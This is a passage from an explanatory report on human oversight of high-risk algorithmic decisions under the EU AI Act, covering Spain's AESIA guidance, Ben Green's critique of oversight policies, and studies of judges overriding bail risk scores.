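AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could cause a real one. But overseers may be more alert when they know they're being tested, and a short session can't show how they perform after months of correct outputs. Airport security staff face a more realistic version, in which software adds images of weapons to scans of real bags. A benefits office could do the same if it stopped each planted case before paying out any money. The planted errors would also have to be as subtle as real ones, or the test would overstate how well its overseers catch errors.

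AESIA acknowledges that it is often impossible for a person to intervene in every action. It still says this level of oversight is usually recommended for high-risk uses, even when volume is high, because harm to people's rights can be difficult to reverse. In the grants example, an official would validate the applications one by one. To follow this advice, the invented benefits office would need its 104 overseers. AESIA sets no maximum caseload and no pass mark for the forced-error test.

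The agency also recommends recording what the system proposed and what the person finally decided. An inspector could then calculate how often overseers override the system. Because a low rate is ambiguous on its own, the inspector could compare it with the error rate in a carefully reviewed sample. If overseers changed only 0.1% of recommendations but 1% were wrong, they would be missing at least 90% of the errors.

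### The delayed start and the unfinished standard

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the part of the Digital Omnibus that amends the AI Act, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under a grace period, the duties also won't apply to many systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly.

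The Commission's updated text shows no changes to Article 14 itself. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Omnibus mostly gave the EU more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but her description of the Omnibus also fits human oversight, because lawmakers postponed the deadline without resolving the open questions.

One reason for the delay was that the standards were late, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. The most relevant here is the draft standard prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight, which AESIA listed as still under development in December 2025. The agency also draws on international standards, some already published, on subjects such as bias in AI-aided decisions, but following these alone does not give a provider the presumption that it complies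 with the Act. If the final European standard requires neither a caseload limit nor testing with real overseers, providers will be able to claim that presumption without either.

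## Ben Green's case against human-oversight policies, and the replies

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that policies around the world, not only the AI Act, assume that human oversight works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 documents: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents about risk scores that US courts and a child-welfare agency use. He argues that most people can't perform the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make bad systems easier to adopt.

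Green sorted the documents by what they require. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise human discretion. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses an automated system for high-impact cases. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input. They include a Washington State law on facial recognition and the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act.

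### Why Green thinks each kind of rule fails

An agency can escape rules on "solely" automated decisions, such as Article 22, by adding a token reviewer. The SCHUFA ruling has since narrowed this loophole in the EU, but Green found similar laws in other countries, such as Argentina and Kenya. These laws also don't cover many of the most disputed systems, because a judge or child-welfare worker already makes the final decision. Some let people request human review after an automated decision, but Green objects that the person harmed then has to start the process, and many won't know they can.

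Discretion helps only if people can tell which outputs to override. Green cites experiments in which people who overrode an algorithm's advice were usually wrong to do so. In practice, people both accept wrong outputs and override correct ones. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they really were. US judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

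None of the documents that call for "meaningful" input defines it precisely. Green infers that overseers must be free to disagree with the system, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. Freedom to disagree again allows bad overrides. In some studies, explanations meant to help people understand an algorithm's output made them trust its recommendations more, even when these were wrong. Overseers also may not weigh all the relevant information, because automation bias persists after training and risk scores can change what people pay attention to. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges and law students who saw a score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations.

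Green's case rests mainly on overseers' poor judgement and over-reliance on AI, and much less on volume and speed. If he is right, the hypothetical benefits office could hire all 104 overseers it needs and still get poor results, because more time doesn't help people who can't tell a good output from a bad one.

### False security and misplaced blame

Green's other main objection is that human oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The court had doubts about the tool, so it required a list of known concerns to accompany each score and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score.

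Green finds this circular. If the score isn't allowed to change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it is supposed to improve sentencing, it has to change some sentences. This criticism seems slightly unfair to the court, which said that scores could inform a sentence without determining it. A score could be one factor among several and still decide a close case. But Green is more convincing when he says that a judge's discretion can't make an unreliable score reliable. The judge has no obvious way of knowing which scores are wrong.

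Human oversight can also shift blame to frontline staff. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a facial-recognition match that Green describes as clearly incorrect. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers, and the detective and commanding officer faced discipline. The chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", but had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

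Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly. An error rate that high arguably makes their conduct look worse, since they should have treated a match as only a weak lead. But the officers hadn't chosen the system, and Green holds the chief and the vendors mainly responsible because they introduced a poorly tested technology, known to have low accuracy on Black faces, despite local opposition.

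### When overrides do more harm than good

Whether overrides improve decisions depends on how many errors overseers catch and how many correct outputs they spoil. Suppose a system has an error rate *p*, and overseers catch a share *d* of the errors. They also wrongly override a share *f* of the correct outputs. If a missed error costs *M* and a wrong override costs *W*, review helps only when

*p* × *d* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *W*

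The left side is the harm that overseers prevent per decision, and the right side is the harm they add. The formula assumes that overriding a wrong output always corrects the error, and it leaves out the overseers' wages.

Suppose, for illustration, that the benefits office makes 10,000 decisions, 1% of them wrong, and its overseers catch 33% of the errors, the share that participants caught in the 1993 flight simulation when reliability stayed constant. They would correct 33 of the 100 errors. If a missed error and a wrongly changed decision are equally harmful, review would do net harm once overseers wrongly changed more than 33 of the 9,900 correct decisions (0.33%). If they wrongly changed 1% of the correct decisions, they would add 99 errors, and the total would rise from 100 to 166.

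That standard is hard to meet because nearly all the advice from a very accurate system is correct, and the members of the US public and West Point cadets in the earlier experiment tended to reject correct advice.

The result changes a lot when one kind of error does more harm than the other. If wrongly stopping someone's benefits does ten times as much harm as wrongly continuing them, overseers who review decisions to stop benefits can wrongly override up to 3.3% of the correct decisions before review does net harm. More than half of all overrides must be right for review to do net good when the two errors are equally harmful, but anything above one in eleven is enough when a missed error is ten times as harmful. An agency could check whether its overrides meet this threshold by having someone carefully re-examine a sample of them, which is much easier than finding the errors that everybody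 missed.

Overseers can also make more wrong overrides without doing net harm when the system is less accurate. If 10% of outputs were wrong and overseers still caught a third of them, they could wrongly override about 3.7% of the correct outputs before oversight did more harm than good, assuming both kinds of error were equally harmful. Human oversight is therefore easiest to justify for systems that make many mistakes, and Green thinks agencies should improve those systems or stop using them.

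### What happened when judges overrode risk scores

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), the largest study of overrides cited here, supports Green, with an important exception. It examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

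Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. Angelova and colleagues used the pattern across judges to estimate how often all defendants below that score would have missed court or been rearrested. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge did not look worse merely for being more lenient.

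On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The study estimates that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% could have done better by flipping a coin. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They were similar to their colleagues in experience and political affiliation, though far fewer had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, which the algorithm did not consider, while the less skilled judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

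The study's estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to reliably identify the skilled ones, even with hundreds of cases per judge on average, so a court couldn't use them to decide which judges may override the algorithm. The study also can't show whether the less skilled judges would have done better with more time. Judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes.

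A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives a more favourable picture of human judgement. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses interim data from the trial on 1,891 first arrests. In a randomly chosen half of cases, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and criminal history. The judge chose between cash bail, which requires the defendant to deposit money to be released, and release without a deposit.

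Seeing the recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. According to Ben-Michael and colleagues' preprint, the judge agreed with the algorithm in about 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation and about 76% after seeing it. But always following the algorithm would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have committed a new offence. If unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who reoffends, the evidence clearly favours the judge over the algorithm. At lower ratios, the evidence is ambiguous.

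The two studies conflict less than they appear to. When the Wisconsin judge saw the recommendations, she or he overrode 11% of those to release without a deposit and 48% of those to impose cash bail, rates much like those in the mid-Atlantic city. The results differ partly because the researchers compared different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, which tests only whether judges can tell risky defendants from safe ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the decisions themselves, and the Wisconsin algorithm recommended cash bail in 37% of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25% when deciding without the algorithm. A judge who ranks defendants less accurately than an algorithm can still do good by correcting its harshness. The tools and courts also differed, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

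Green himself reports another counterexample, from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Child-welfare staff there use an algorithm's score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, and an evaluation found that they overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Staff who take these calls may know things about the family that the score leaves out. Similarly, the skilled bail judges seem to have made good use of information that their algorithm lacked.

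Recommendations may also affect decisions without changing the judge's view of the case. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. These results are consistent with recommendations changing the personal consequences of a decision for the judge. For instance, a judge who releases someone against the algorithm's advice may expect more blame if the release goes wrong, and so has a reason to follow the advice however carefully they have read the file.

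*Man and machine* (2026), a review of the research on AI in judicial decisions, concludes that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It also finds substantial gaps in what researchers know about how judges respond to the tools' advice. That makes it hard to defend a general claim about whether people can oversee algorithms.

### Overseers and discrimination

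Article 14 also relies on human oversight to protect fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers provide this protection. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. Some decided alone, some with advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some with advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

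The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination, even though the researchers had told people using it that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the professionals' decisions but not nationality bias.

The participants may have noticed the bias but followed the advice because they expected to earn more, since their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant performed. Inattention may therefore not explain their decisions, and more time per case would do little for overseers with an incentive to follow biased advice. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance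 on when to override. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

### Institutional oversight

Green proposes institutional oversight, in which an agency has to justify an algorithm before using it. He does not want agencies to let algorithms run without people.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report on whether the algorithm is appropriate. Green would ban some uses outright, such as police facial recognition. For other uses, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. To count as trustworthy, an algorithm must pass rigorous tests for the task and be open to inspection.

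| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency also needs evidence that this improves decisions. Green suggests starting with experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then running experiments with the staff who would use the system. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. When Green wrote, none of the policies he surveyed required testing people and algorithms together before use. The forced-error mode that Spain's regulator recommends comes close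 to such a test.

In the second stage, the agency publishes its report and can't use the algorithm until the public or an elected body approves it. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. The council discusses each proposal at a public meeting before it votes. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the procedure they already use for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal and must respond to public comments.

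This could reduce case-by-case review. Deciding who qualifies for a benefit that goes to everyone below a fixed income requires little discretion, so if the system tested well, Green would let it make most or all of the decisions. Under the Spanish guideline, an official would validate each application. Green's approach makes better use of scarce attention here, provided the tests are good and people can still challenge a wrong decision.

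### Replies to Green

One reply is that agencies should design human oversight better before giving up on it. Green partly agrees. He mentions evidence that people work better with an algorithm if they make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion, and he says it is an open question how much design improvements could achieve.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four groups of three people to oversee an AI that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look where they thought the AI was weak, or to concentrate on borderline grades. The groups then designed interfaces on paper, so the study offers ideas for better oversight but no evidence that these ideas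 would help people catch more errors.

Green doubts that design or training can fully solve the problem. Agencies adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than people, and then ask the same people to check the predictions, which he thinks is harder than making them. This is a good argument against relying on overseers who only repeat the algorithm's task with the same information, but it is weaker when overseers have information the algorithm lacks. An official who phones a claimant and learns that the system used last year's income can correct the error without being better than the system at assessing claims in general.

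Others defend human oversight for reasons besides catching errors. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) argue that it supports accountability, because a person or organisation can be legally liable and an AI system can't. They add that people can bring empathy to a decision. For example, a teacher who learns that a failing student is caring for siblings can extend a deadline, whereas a fixed rule would penalise the student. Green himself acknowledges that people find it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them, and that decisions involving ethics and context require human judgement.

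These benefits are real, and a count of corrected errors would miss them, but they also depend on attention. A doctor who signs a denial in 1.2 seconds has not shown the patient any empathy, and it is hard to see how the signature respects the patient's dignity. Accountability has a similar problem, because holding overseers liable for errors they had no realistic chance of catching repeats what Green criticises in Detroit. Corrêa and colleagues warn that the AI Act could place too much of the burden on individual overseers, whom they call the weakest link. They want the organisation that uses the system to define and test the oversight tasks first.

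Institutional oversight also has drawbacks. Reports, experiments and public meetings take time, and delay is harmful if the algorithm would have been better than the officials it was meant to help. Small agencies might struggle to run the experiments. Approval could also become a formality, since councillors have limited attention too and may not read a long technical report closely. Green concedes that robust public participation remains an open challenge. Still, a council has to examine each system only once, or once per major update, whereas the invented benefits office must handle 10,000 decisions a day.

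Public scrutiny doesn't necessarily improve decisions either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then soon returned to normal. Misconduct rates barely changed. This is only indirect evidence, because voters were evaluating the judges rather than deciding whether to adopt an algorithm.

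Green's last reply to proposals for better human oversight is that even perfect review can't justify an unjust system. If overseers caught every false facial-recognition match, police could still use the technology to watch people who had done nothing wrong, and critics would find it harder to oppose because there would be no errors to point to. This objection concerns what governments should be allowed to do, so evidence about overrides can't settle it. It also applies to Green's own proposal, since a council's vote could make an unjust system look more legitimate than an overseer's signature would. Green proposes banning certain uses to prevent this, but someone would still have to decide which uses to ban.
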